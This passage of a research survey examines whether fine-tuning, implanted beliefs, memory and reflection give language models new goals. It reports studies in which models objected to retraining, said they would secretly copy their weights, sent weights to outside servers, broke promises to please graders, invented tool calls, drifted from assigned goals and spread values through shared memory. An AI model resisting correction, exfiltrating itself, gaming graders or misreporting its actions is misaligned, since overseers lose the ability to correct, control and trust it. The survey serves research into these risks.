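If a model behaves differently after this kind of training, it may have gained a new terminal goal, or it may be applying an old value to a new belief, like the sailor who kept his vow but learned that whales aren't fish.

A language model could also be imitating a character. It learned to continue text by many different writers and speakers, and documents about a certain kind of AI may prompt it to continue in that AI's voice. *Social Priors* (2026) mentions a theory of this type, the Persona Selection Model, according to which later stages of training select among characters the model learned from the text it was first trained on.

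Finally, the change may affect only what the model says, not how it performs tasks. This is a serious possibility even for preferences that nobody implanted. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that five leading models had consistent preferences among entities that people might donate to. The models' advice followed these preferences, and they refused more often to recommend donating to entities they liked less. But the results were mixed when the models did work that was supposed to benefit one of the entities. On a set of reading questions, two models did slightly better for the entities they preferred, one did worse and two showed no significant difference. On complex tasks, the preferences had no detectable effect on performance.

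### A model taught that some AIs are moral persons

In 2026 a researcher on an AI safety training programme tested how a model would behave after being taught a new belief about the moral status of AI. The researcher invented a consortium of university experts who in 2027 assess fourteen advanced AI agents with long-term memory and conclude that eleven are moral persons, whose interests create real claims on the people who use them. The researcher then generated 6,903 documents of about 1,000 tokens each, all set in this world, and fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B, on them three times over.

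The model came to hold the belief fairly deeply, according to Slocum and colleagues' behavioural measures. The researcher had expected a controversial claim about an organisation that doesn't exist to be harder to instil.

The first test of the fine-tuned model's sympathies was a set of 50 questions about a dispute between an AI agent and its user. The agent has taken money from the user's bitcoin wallet and says it deserves the money because it has been doing degrading work, writing clickbait without pay. Another language model judged whether each answer sympathised with the human, the AI or neither. The original Qwen model almost never sympathised with the AI, while the fine-tuned model did so in 38% of its answers. The original model sympathised with the AI even more often than that when the researcher put the account of the consortium in its prompt.

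The fine-tuned model may have done less well because it needed a cue to use what it had learned, and most of the 50 questions contained none. In one conversation, a user wanted to delete an annoying language model, and the fine-tuned model replied that people are generally free to delete a local copy. When the user added that this was a "long-horizon agent", a phrase from the training documents, it began to discuss whether deleting the agent might be like ending a person's life.

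An old value applied to a new belief explains these answers well. A model trained on human writing will have often met the idea that exploiting persons is wrong. If it now believes that some AIs are persons, sympathy for an unpaid AI follows without any new goal. The effect of the prompt supports this explanation, because a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters and so can't have stored a new goal in them.

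However, a prompt can change a model's answers without convincing it of anything. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in the prompt of a smaller Qwen model. When the unmodified model went along with a fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it treated the fact as its own knowledge only 9% of the time. When they used a method that translates the model's activity partway through its computation into words, terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more often than when the prompt contained no fact. So the prompted model in the bitcoin dispute may have been accepting a premise for the sake of the conversation, and its greater sympathy doesn't show that it believed in AI personhood more deeply than the fine-tuned model did.

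### What the same model said and did under pressure

The researcher then used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model holds a conversation with the model under test and another scores the transcript. The test covered seven scenarios, with up to 30 turns per conversation. The fine-tuned model completed each scenario five times, but some of the original model's runs failed, so the comparison was often between five conversations and four.

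The largest change came in an interview about AI welfare. The fine-tuned model called itself a moral person and objected to retraining. In one run, the auditor asked whether it would secretly copy its weights (its parameters) to another server to avoid deletion, and it answered yes. It said it would oppose retraining by arguing and negotiating. It described disabling a shutdown as illegitimate and distinguished that from copying itself.

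Some of the model's high scores for bad behaviour arose because the judge didn't know about the implanted belief and penalised the model for inventing the consortium. Under questioning, the model became confused, sometimes admitting that it had made the consortium up and sometimes insisting again that it was real.

Qwen3-32B's more alarming statements look like imitation. The experts' verdict covered eleven particular systems in 2027. Qwen3-32B was not one of them, but it applied the verdict to itself and in one transcript counted itself among the fourteen systems tested. It also claimed to have goals "not specified in any prompt or reward signal", and the account used to generate the documents describes the assessed agents in almost the same words. Inference from the verdict alone would not explain why the model attributed those agents' history to itself.

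Another scenario involved confidential evidence that a company was mistreating AIs. It revealed little because the fine-tuned model had started inventing tool calls, reporting software actions it hadn't taken. The researcher thought this explained most of the model's bad scores in that scenario.

In the other five scenarios, it behaved much like the original model. In one, it could stop its own shutdown, and in another, it could blackmail an executive who was planning to shut it down. In the other three, it had to decide whether to delete a long-running AI's memory, whether to make unauthorised payments to an AI that complained of unpaid work, and how to divide a scarce resource between a human and an AI with equal needs.

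If training had given the model a strong terminal goal of protecting AIs, or itself, these were good opportunities to pursue it, though five runs of each could easily miss a small effect. The results also fit poorly with the idea that the model was consistently applying an old value to its new belief, since the belief was relevant to all five. The workplace setting contained none of the phrases from the documents, so it probably often failed to activate the belief. The researcher ran out of time and money before auditing the prompted model, which would have had the verdict in its context throughout.

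### Models trained to say that they are AGI

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to claim to be conscious. The models then expressed sadness about being shut down, a wish for memory and opposition to monitoring, none of which was part of the claim they had learned to make. Rivera and Africa (2026) built on this work in *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?*

Rivera and Africa trained three models on 600 questions and answers in which the model describes itself as artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They trained control models to deny being AGI. They checked that the training data contained nothing about escaping, resisting shutdown or evading oversight. They then gave the models tools and observed each one in 20 conversations.

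| Model | AGI version's score for concerning behaviour, compared with its control |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.45 higher (5.35 against 3.90) |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.25 higher |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.10 lower |

The differences for Qwen and DeepSeek were within the margin of error, but GPT-4.1 changed considerably. In one scenario, the model found information that its developers were about to retrain it and that it could send its weights elsewhere. The version that claimed to be AGI sent them to an outside server in both of its runs, while the original model and the control never did. When a scenario included a shutdown script but no threat to replace the model's goals, the AGI version showed no clear increase in resistance.

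Sending the weights away goes beyond talk, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 had acquired a terminal goal of survival. Fiction and commentary are full of powerful AIs that try to escape, and the model may have been acting out that role. Rivera and Africa say that the model did seem to be role-playing to some degree, but that the distinction between playing a role and having the goal will matter less once models really are AGI. That is fair as far as the danger goes, but the distinction still matters for predicting what a model will do in a situation that the role doesn't cover.

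The model also may not have believed it was AGI. It had learned to make the claim but hadn't read any evidence for it. A commenter on the post suggested that this training might teach lying or arrogance. The commenter proposed first training a model on news articles in which scientists recognise a certain system as AGI, then teaching the model that it is that system.

### Beliefs about what earns reward

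Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided several of these difficulties in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning had taught models to seek high scores from the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, at the expense of what users or developers want. A model's ordinary behaviour can't reveal this when the grader rewards the same behaviour that users and developers want.

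They therefore trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are swapped. The documents describe what each party prefers but never how AI models respond, so the model has no example to imitate. The two parties have opposing preferences because, in earlier trials, models that learned about only one party's preference often assumed that the others shared it.

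Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool on a coding task that it couldn't finish without that tool. Højmark and colleagues ran this test on two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved early and late in its reinforcement training. Neither version had received safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
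|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and about 2 in the early version. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes recalled that leadership wanted honesty but then decided to do what the grader would pass. A second test, in which models could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

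They found something similar with trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. To compare models, they used the difference in log-odds:

Gap = logit R(grader wants f, other party doesn't) − logit R(other party wants f, grader doesn't)

Here R is how often the model's code has feature f, and logit R is log(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Across four versions of o3 and 14 sets of tasks, the average gap grew during training when the grader was one of the two parties. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and leadership, or between either of them and European law. This makes it less likely that the gap grew only because later versions were better at absorbing documents.

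The implanted belief works here much as news about the bridge did for the courier. The late version already had some disposition to do what graders reward, and the documents changed its belief about what they reward. The model broke the promise by using a tool, so the result can't be explained as mere talk. Imitation is also a poor explanation, because the documents don't show anyone breaking promises.

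The change that matters more for the question of new motivations happened earlier, between the two versions of o3. The same documents had a small effect on one version and a very large effect on the other. Reinforcement seems to have strengthened a motivation to satisfy graders, which learning a fact then redirected. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned by reinforcement to cheat on its tests. On one feature of style, it shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

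Their measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid modification or gain influence later. The second model would stop trying to please graders once it believed they could no longer affect anything it cared about.

### When narrow training spreads

In the experiments so far, a new belief is supposed to explain the change in behaviour, but researchers have also found large changes after training that conveys hardly any new facts. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, describe the best-known case, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. When asked about topics unrelated to programming, the model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves or advocated wiping out humanity.

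Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues define it as an increase in bad behaviour on subjects outside the training examples after fine-tuning, where the increase isn't just a loss of ability. This definition excludes a model that gives bad medical advice after being trained on bad medical advice.

According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), it is still contested why fine-tuning on a narrow bad habit can make a model broadly misaligned, and there are three kinds of explanation. One is that fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned character already latent in the model. Another is that the model responds to the intentions or context implied by the training examples, such as that whoever writes insecure code without a warning means harm. The third concerns the training process itself. Soligo and colleagues argue that broad misalignment is a more stable solution than one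 narrow bad habit and fits the training data better.

The evidence for a latent character is fairly good. *Follow the Gradient* reports that Wang and colleagues found internal features associated with a misaligned character, which predict the bad behaviour and can be used to control it. Other researchers have traced such features to documents in the model's original training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares models fine-tuned in different ways and finds that some of the same internal components are prominent in all of them. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explaining the effect by treating models like people, and argues for studying how training data generalises. The two approaches may be compatible, since a "character" could be a convenient name for a set of behaviours that generalise together.

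The most recent explanation concerns how strongly the model disbelieves what it is taught. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to harmless questions about maths, trivia, cooking and sport. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. A mild trivia error might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extreme one might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The more strongly the model had disbelieved the answers before training, the more misaligned it became on unrelated questions. In maths, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme, with little loss of ability.

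They then changed twelve facts from recent news, one at a time, and compared two ways of teaching each falsehood. They generated one set of answers by instructing a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the other set, they gave the model a coherent story about a world in which the falsehood was true. They removed the instructions and the story before training, so both sets contained only questions and answers. The story-based answers produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Models trained on either set asserted the falsehood, but a probe showed that those trained on the story-based answers mostly came to represent it as true, whereas for many of the others the probe's reading still favoured the truth. With the instructed answers, misalignment correlated with remaining belief in the truth, at 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another.

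Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the inconsistency causes the misalignment, because the model is learning to assert what it doesn't believe. If so, training changes a model's dispositions most when the model fails to learn the fact, which is nearly the reverse of new knowledge creating new motivations. But they tested only twelve facts, the two sets of answers also differed in wording, and one fact, about Pluto, produced more misalignment than expected from the model's surviving belief. They also haven't tested fine-tuning on synthetic documents, so their result may not apply to the model that learned about moral persons.

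In the AGI experiment, GPT-4.1 may have learned to say it was AGI without believing it. If so, some of its bad behaviour may have come from learning to assert a falsehood. Comparing it with the control model wouldn't reveal this, because the control learned to deny being AGI and presumably already believed it wasn't.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether first changing what a model believes about its own conduct can prevent emergent misalignment. The experiment trained a Llama model on about 56,000 documents in which exploiting flaws in a scoring system is compatible with being well behaved, because it helps developers find the flaws. This didn't prevent the misalignment that comes from learning to exploit such flaws. Perhaps the model never believed the documents deeply enough, as the title suggests, or perhaps its beliefs about the conduct aren't what makes the misalignment spread.

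It is doubtful that emergent misalignment amounts to a new terminal goal. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, after training on thirteen datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways. A single new goal, such as harming people, wouldn't easily explain this variety. Most of the evidence also consists of answers to questions, so it is unclear how far the models would act on what they say.

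### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Experiments on the model that learned about moral persons could help researchers decide among the four explanations, because each predicts a different result when the training or the situation changes.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| New terminal goal | Convince the model that the experts have withdrawn their verdict | It goes on protecting AIs |
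| Old value, new belief | Convince it of the same thing, and that the experts now think octopuses are persons | It stops protecting AIs and starts protecting octopuses |
| Imitated character | Keep the verdict in the documents but remove every description of how the AI agents behave | It no longer claims goals of its own or endorses copying itself |
| Mere talk | Remind it of the verdict, then give it tools and a choice in which protecting an AI has a cost | Its answers change but its actions don't |

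Withdrawing the verdict applies the test of removing a belief to a language model. The researchers would have to use Slocum and colleagues' measures to confirm that the old belief was gone, since a model that still half believed the verdict would have an ordinary reason to keep acting on it. They would also need a control model trained on the same amount of unrelated text, because further fine-tuning might change the behaviour regardless of what the documents contained.

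Højmark and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this test, since opposite beliefs produced opposite behaviour. But they gave the beliefs to separate copies of the model instead of implanting a belief in one copy and then removing it.

A model that kept protecting AIs after the verdict was gone might still be acting only from habit, like the heavily trained rats that kept pressing a lever for food they would refuse. To check, the researchers could block the model's usual way of protecting an AI and leave open another that it had never used. Only a goal would give the model a reason to look for the other way.

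## Memory and reflection in AI agents after release

In the experiments on implanted beliefs, researchers chose what the model learned, whereas a deployed agent learns from users, documents and its own mistakes. Until recently, agents lost what they had learned when a session ended, so a language model's conclusions about its goals in one conversation could not affect the next. Some agents now keep what they learn between tasks, which researchers call continual learning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series, describes three ways continual learning could change an agent's goals.

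### Notes and weights

Most deployed agents with memory store it as text. Downes (2026) explains in *What is agent memory?* that the model itself keeps nothing between conversations, so a separate system has to store text and return it to the model later. Retraining the model continuously would take too much energy and computing power.

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes an agent that spends most of its time asleep. When a scheduled task or other event wakes it, the agent does a piece of work, saves information about what happened, and goes back to sleep. The next run can start from that information.

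Some agents also revise their notes between tasks, which Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) calls "dreaming". As 杨 reported in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (2026), Claude once wrote down the wrong location for a building while playing *Pokémon Red*, trusted the note, and kept walking into the same trap. It later compared its notes with the game log, corrected the mistake, and got through, all without any change to its weights.

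In the same experiments, newer models were more selective about what they recorded. Over 10,000 steps, the older Sonnet 3.7 recorded almost everything and filled 413 files. Fable 5 kept nine files of plans and tested rules, and got further in the game. A capable agent therefore already decides which of its conclusions its later runs will read.

Notes can become outdated, much as learned values do. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites a study in which the facts changed after an agent had recorded them. An agent that only added to its notes scored 0.21, compared with 0.31 for an agent with no memory.

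People can read and remove what an agent stores as text. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool*, developers control where and how an agent's notes are stored, and i-SCOOP describes how they can make a memory store read-only or permanently delete it along with every earlier version. A change to the weights has no corresponding line of text to delete. Weights can also change after release without anyone planning it. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a controlled experiment in which a coding agent retrained the model it ran on without being told to.

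More generally, according to the 2026 series, an update is safer if people can read it and if it can move the agent only a limited distance from the version its developers tested. Text usually does better than weight changes on both counts, though researchers may learn to read some weight changes.

The difference also affects what counts as a new goal. Suppose an agent writes itself a note that it should protect other AI agents whatever the consequences. The model's parameters haven't changed, and deleting the note would probably end the behaviour. But until then, the system made up of the model and its notes will act on that goal in every run.

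### Work whose incentives nobody chose

Before release, a developer can choose the tasks a model trains on and remove those that reward bad behaviour. After release, an agent learns from whatever job a customer gives it. The series compares this to another stage of training, with the objective of doing that job well. The agent should come to resemble whatever kind of agent does the job best.

As a rough parallel, people who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and people who work in sales often get better at manipulating others. The series cites an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained an AI agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it.

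Suppose a company deploys a customer-service agent and measures it by how many complaints it closes. The agent finds that customers often give up when asked for the same document twice. If it records this tactic in notes, a manager may come across the line "ask for the receipt again" and delete it. If it learns the tactic through its weights, the manager has no such line to find, and the habit may spread to unrelated subjects, as in emergent misalignment.

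This route could give an agent a new terminal goal, but it doesn't have to. The customer-service agent might have learned only that a trick works, in which case it would drop the trick if the company began counting satisfied customers instead. Repeated reward could also strengthen a lasting motivation to score well, as it seems to have done between the early and late versions of o3.

The series suggests several ways to prevent the change. Developers could keep the updates in text or limit how much the updates can change the agent. If the weights change, developers could give the agent a little training in its intended character before it goes back to work each day. It would also help to know more about why models generalise as they do, because nobody can yet reliably predict which jobs would cause the change.

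### New beliefs under old values

Memory can also redirect an agent without changing its values. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) gives the example of an agent that values being helpful, harmless and honest toward people. While working on something else, it concludes that "LLM agents are a type of person" and saves the conclusion. It now has a reason to treat other AI agents the same way, including ones its users want to delete.

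Herd compares this to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. The child may have cared about animals all along. In both cases, the new belief changes what an existing value applies to without creating a new terminal goal.

That doesn't make the change any easier to prevent. A developer can't simply stop the agent from learning, because the memory that stores a belief about personhood also stores useful facts, such as where to file reports. Herd thinks it would be hard to separate the lessons that shift an agent's values in practice from those that make it useful.

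In April 2025, Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory in this way, and thought agents were still too incompetent to do so. The *Pokémon* experiments suggest that this obstacle is largely gone, but they concerned buildings and battles and don't show an agent revising its idea of a person.

### Whether an agent would question its goals

In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), Herd argues that an agent able to remember its conclusions will eventually reason about its own goals. Suppose a user asks it to evaluate a product. After sorting the reviews, it asks itself why it was sorting them, and answers that it needed to judge the product. It then asks why it was judging the product, and answers that the user requested it. Usually the agent will stop there and hand over the result. But asking what a task is for has been useful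 at every step so far, and the agent may eventually ask why it does what users request.

An agent with memory could save its answer, which it would otherwise lose at the end of the session, so this line of thought would need to occur only once to have a lasting effect.

A natural objection is that an agent can think hard about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching, and that questioning the goal doesn't help achieve it. A robot fetching coffee won't fetch it any faster by considering whether to fetch something else.

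The 2026 series replies that the two kinds of thinking are hard to keep apart. Working out how to achieve a large goal often involves deciding whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, so even an agent built purely for competence will have learned to question goals. Herd adds that an agent may need to find out what its highest goals are. Because these goals are implicit in the network's weights, the agent's understanding of them is bound to be imprecise, and it will probably do badly at a goal it misunderstands.

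The reply is convincing about clarifying a goal but less convincing about replacing one. Under the goal-preservation argument, an agent with a definite goal, such as the courier robot, still has good reason to keep it. A language model may instead have several conflicting tendencies and no definite goal to preserve, which would make it more like Omohundro's traveller with circular preferences.

Herd doesn't claim to know what such an agent would decide. It might conclude that its goal is to follow instructions, and carry on as before. It might decide that being harmless matters most and that people must be kept safe by force. Or it might notice that its goals compete for its time, rank them, and try to stop its future self from changing the ranking. In that last case, reflection would change the agent's goals once and then make them harder to change, which counts against the view that learning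 must keep producing new goals.

There is little evidence about what happens when a model reasons about its goals at length. As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiments that tested this directly. Herd had one long conversation on the subject with Claude Opus 4.1, which could follow most of the reasoning but needed a lot of prompting to explore it in depth.

### Many values become cases of one

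If an agent reflects on its goals, it may come to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Richard Ngo calls this value systematization. His main example is the utilitarian, who begins with roughly the same moral intuitions as everyone else and ends up caring mainly about maximising welfare.

For instance, an AI medical assistant might start out valuing honesty and kindness separately. After many conversations, it notices that both tend to earn patients' trust, and it adopts trust as the value behind them. Its behaviour stays the same in most cases. Then a patient asks about a mistake that nobody else will discover, and a lie would preserve more trust than the truth. The old values conflicted or favoured honesty in this case, but the new one favours the lie. If the agent now lies whenever doing so builds trust, and would have rejected that policy before, it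 has a new terminal goal.

The series lists four things that could set off this kind of reflection:

- The agent's goals may conflict, as being helpful and being harmless sometimes do.
- Its developers may ask for it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out the character the company wants it to have, expresses the hope that Claude will reflect on its core values and find that it endorses them.
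- It may meet a situation in which people have no clear preferences for it to follow.
- It may change its mind about what exists, as in an ontological crisis.

The philosopher Derek Parfit provides an example of the last. He came to believe that being the same person over time consists only of psychological continuity, such as links of memory and character. If so, he reasoned, no sharp boundary separates your future self from other people. He concluded that it makes no sense to care greatly about your own future welfare and not at all about anyone else's, so his view of what persons are gave him a reason to care about strangers.

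An AI that values the welfare of conscious beings might become convinced that consciousness, as people ordinarily think of it, doesn't exist. It could then go on valuing whatever people had been calling consciousness, start valuing something else that does exist under its new theory, or conclude that nothing matters.

Someone could accept all of Parfit's metaphysics of personal identity and still care most about the person who will wake up in her bed tomorrow. A Humean would say that the metaphysics would lead her to concern for strangers only if she also wanted her concerns to follow real boundaries. So Parfit's example shows how a discovery can change what a reflective person cares about, but not that the same discovery would change every learner.

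Systematization can be an improvement, as when people extend their moral concern to animals. It can also lead to the extreme view that killing everyone would be justified because it would end all suffering. To steer this process, the series recommends that agents reason and store their conclusions in ordinary language, so that a monitor could notice an alarming change before the agent acts on it. Thorough training in a good character might also keep reflection from overturning the agent's main values. The series predicts that agents will reflect on their goals, but acknowledges that several other researchers disagree.

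### Values that spread between copies

The third route requires one copy of a model to have a value and some way to pass it to the others. So far, this has mostly required people. Adele Lopez has documented chatbot characters that persuaded users to post "seed prompts", pieces of text that help other people call up the same character.

A shared memory would remove the need for a human go-between. Several coding agents on the same project already read the same instruction file. If a thousand copies of an agent share one memory store, and one copy writes in it that agents should avoid being replaced, all thousand may read that note in their next run.

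Alex Mallen argues that an AI that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass its values on to future copies, since they could then help it. An AI that only wants to finish today's report has no such reason, so the desire for influence is likely to end up in more copies even if the two values arise equally often. The routes can also combine. For example, an agent might pick up a bad habit at work, turn it into a general goal by reflecting on it, and then write that goal into the shared memory.

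Separate memories would close the direct channel, and a readable shared memory would at least let people see what was spreading and remove it. But if everything an agent has learned is in a few readable files, the agent can copy itself by copying those files, without stealing any weights. Bronsdon also quotes a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents that found more work on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it or giving it up.

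### Drift over long tasks

No one has yet directly tested any of these routes in a deployed agent with months of memory. Researchers have studied a shorter version of the problem, in which an agent drifts from its assigned goal during one long task.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a portfolio in a simulated stock market. They told the models either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. They then applied pressure in the other direction, for example through emails from unhappy stakeholders, but never told the models to change their goal. The drift score was the share of its budget that a model invested in line with its goal without the pressure, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2.

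Models told to maximise profit had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, while those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" removed most of the drift. Much of it may therefore have come from the vague instruction, since a fund manager might reasonably think that the stakeholders' wishes matter.

In a second test, closer to the carpenter's story, the models first had to pursue profit as a means to their real goal of reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from that goal after only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always went back to buying low-emission stocks, even after 64 rounds, though it sometimes failed to sell all of the others.

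Arike and colleagues then tested whether the models drifted because they were losing track of a distant instruction. Drift was much lower when one long message repeating a single token replaced the profit-seeking phase, which suggests that the length of the intervening text was not the main cause. When the researchers kept the phase but replaced the model's own replies with random text, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that the models were copying their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

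Newer models resist goal drift much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. But when the researchers had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the same direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the stock-trading tests.

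### A changed goal or a forgotten instruction

An agent that stops following its instructions may have a new goal, but there are simpler explanations, and each would call for a different remedy.

| What has happened | What the agent says its goal is | What should bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| It has lost track of the instruction | Something else, or it is unsure | Repeating the instruction |
| It is copying earlier behaviour | The original goal | Removing the history |
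| It reads the instruction differently | Its own version of the original goal | A clearer instruction |
| It has a new goal | The new goal, unless it hides it | Deleting the note that holds the goal, or retraining if the weights hold it |

Many of the models Menon and colleagues tested fit the second row. In one test, the models took over a portfolio full of low-emission stocks when their goal was profit. They stated the goal correctly and spent each new budget on profitable stocks, but didn't sell the low-emission ones. A model that had developed a motivation to lower emissions would have spent the new money on low-emission stocks.

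GPT-5-mini fits the third row, because it followed its goal perfectly only when the instructions stated explicitly that the whole budget included the stocks it already held. GPT-4o mini is harder to classify. In the hardest of Arike and colleagues' tests, its stated goal conflicted with its instructions in a large majority of runs. That could be a new goal or another case of continuing the pattern in its context.

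Other results are ambiguous even when the transcript is available. Menon and colleagues let models pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote their original instructions to demand low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. They may have missed the change, or they may have detected it and chosen to follow their earlier behaviour.

### What accumulated context does to beliefs and actions

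An agent's opinions can also shift during a long session. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views before and after a task. In some tasks, a model debated another model about moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe, or the other model tried to persuade it over ten rounds. In others, it read up to 80,000 words by political writers or researched them online, and then answered questions on subjects such as gun control. The researchers also tested the models' actions by giving them tasks in which the choice of tool implied taking a side.

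| Activity | GPT-5, stated views changed | GPT-5, actions changed | Claude Sonnet 4, stated views changed | Claude Sonnet 4, actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion with information | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Online research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

During persuasive conversations, models' stated views changed early and then levelled off, while their actions kept changing. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions considerably more often than its stated views, so asking a model whether its views have changed is a poor way to find out.

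These figures don't show whether a model's values or its beliefs changed. A model that changes its answer to a moral dilemma may have learned something about the case, may weigh honesty and loyalty differently, or may just be agreeing with whoever spoke last. The last explanation is less likely when the change came from reading, because nobody was arguing with the model.

In all of these experiments, the change could disappear when the session ended. An agent with memory could save its new opinion as a one-line note, and in later runs it would read the conclusion without the debate that produced it. If the argument was bad, the agent could not easily tell unless it had also kept the transcript and checked it, as Claude did with the building.
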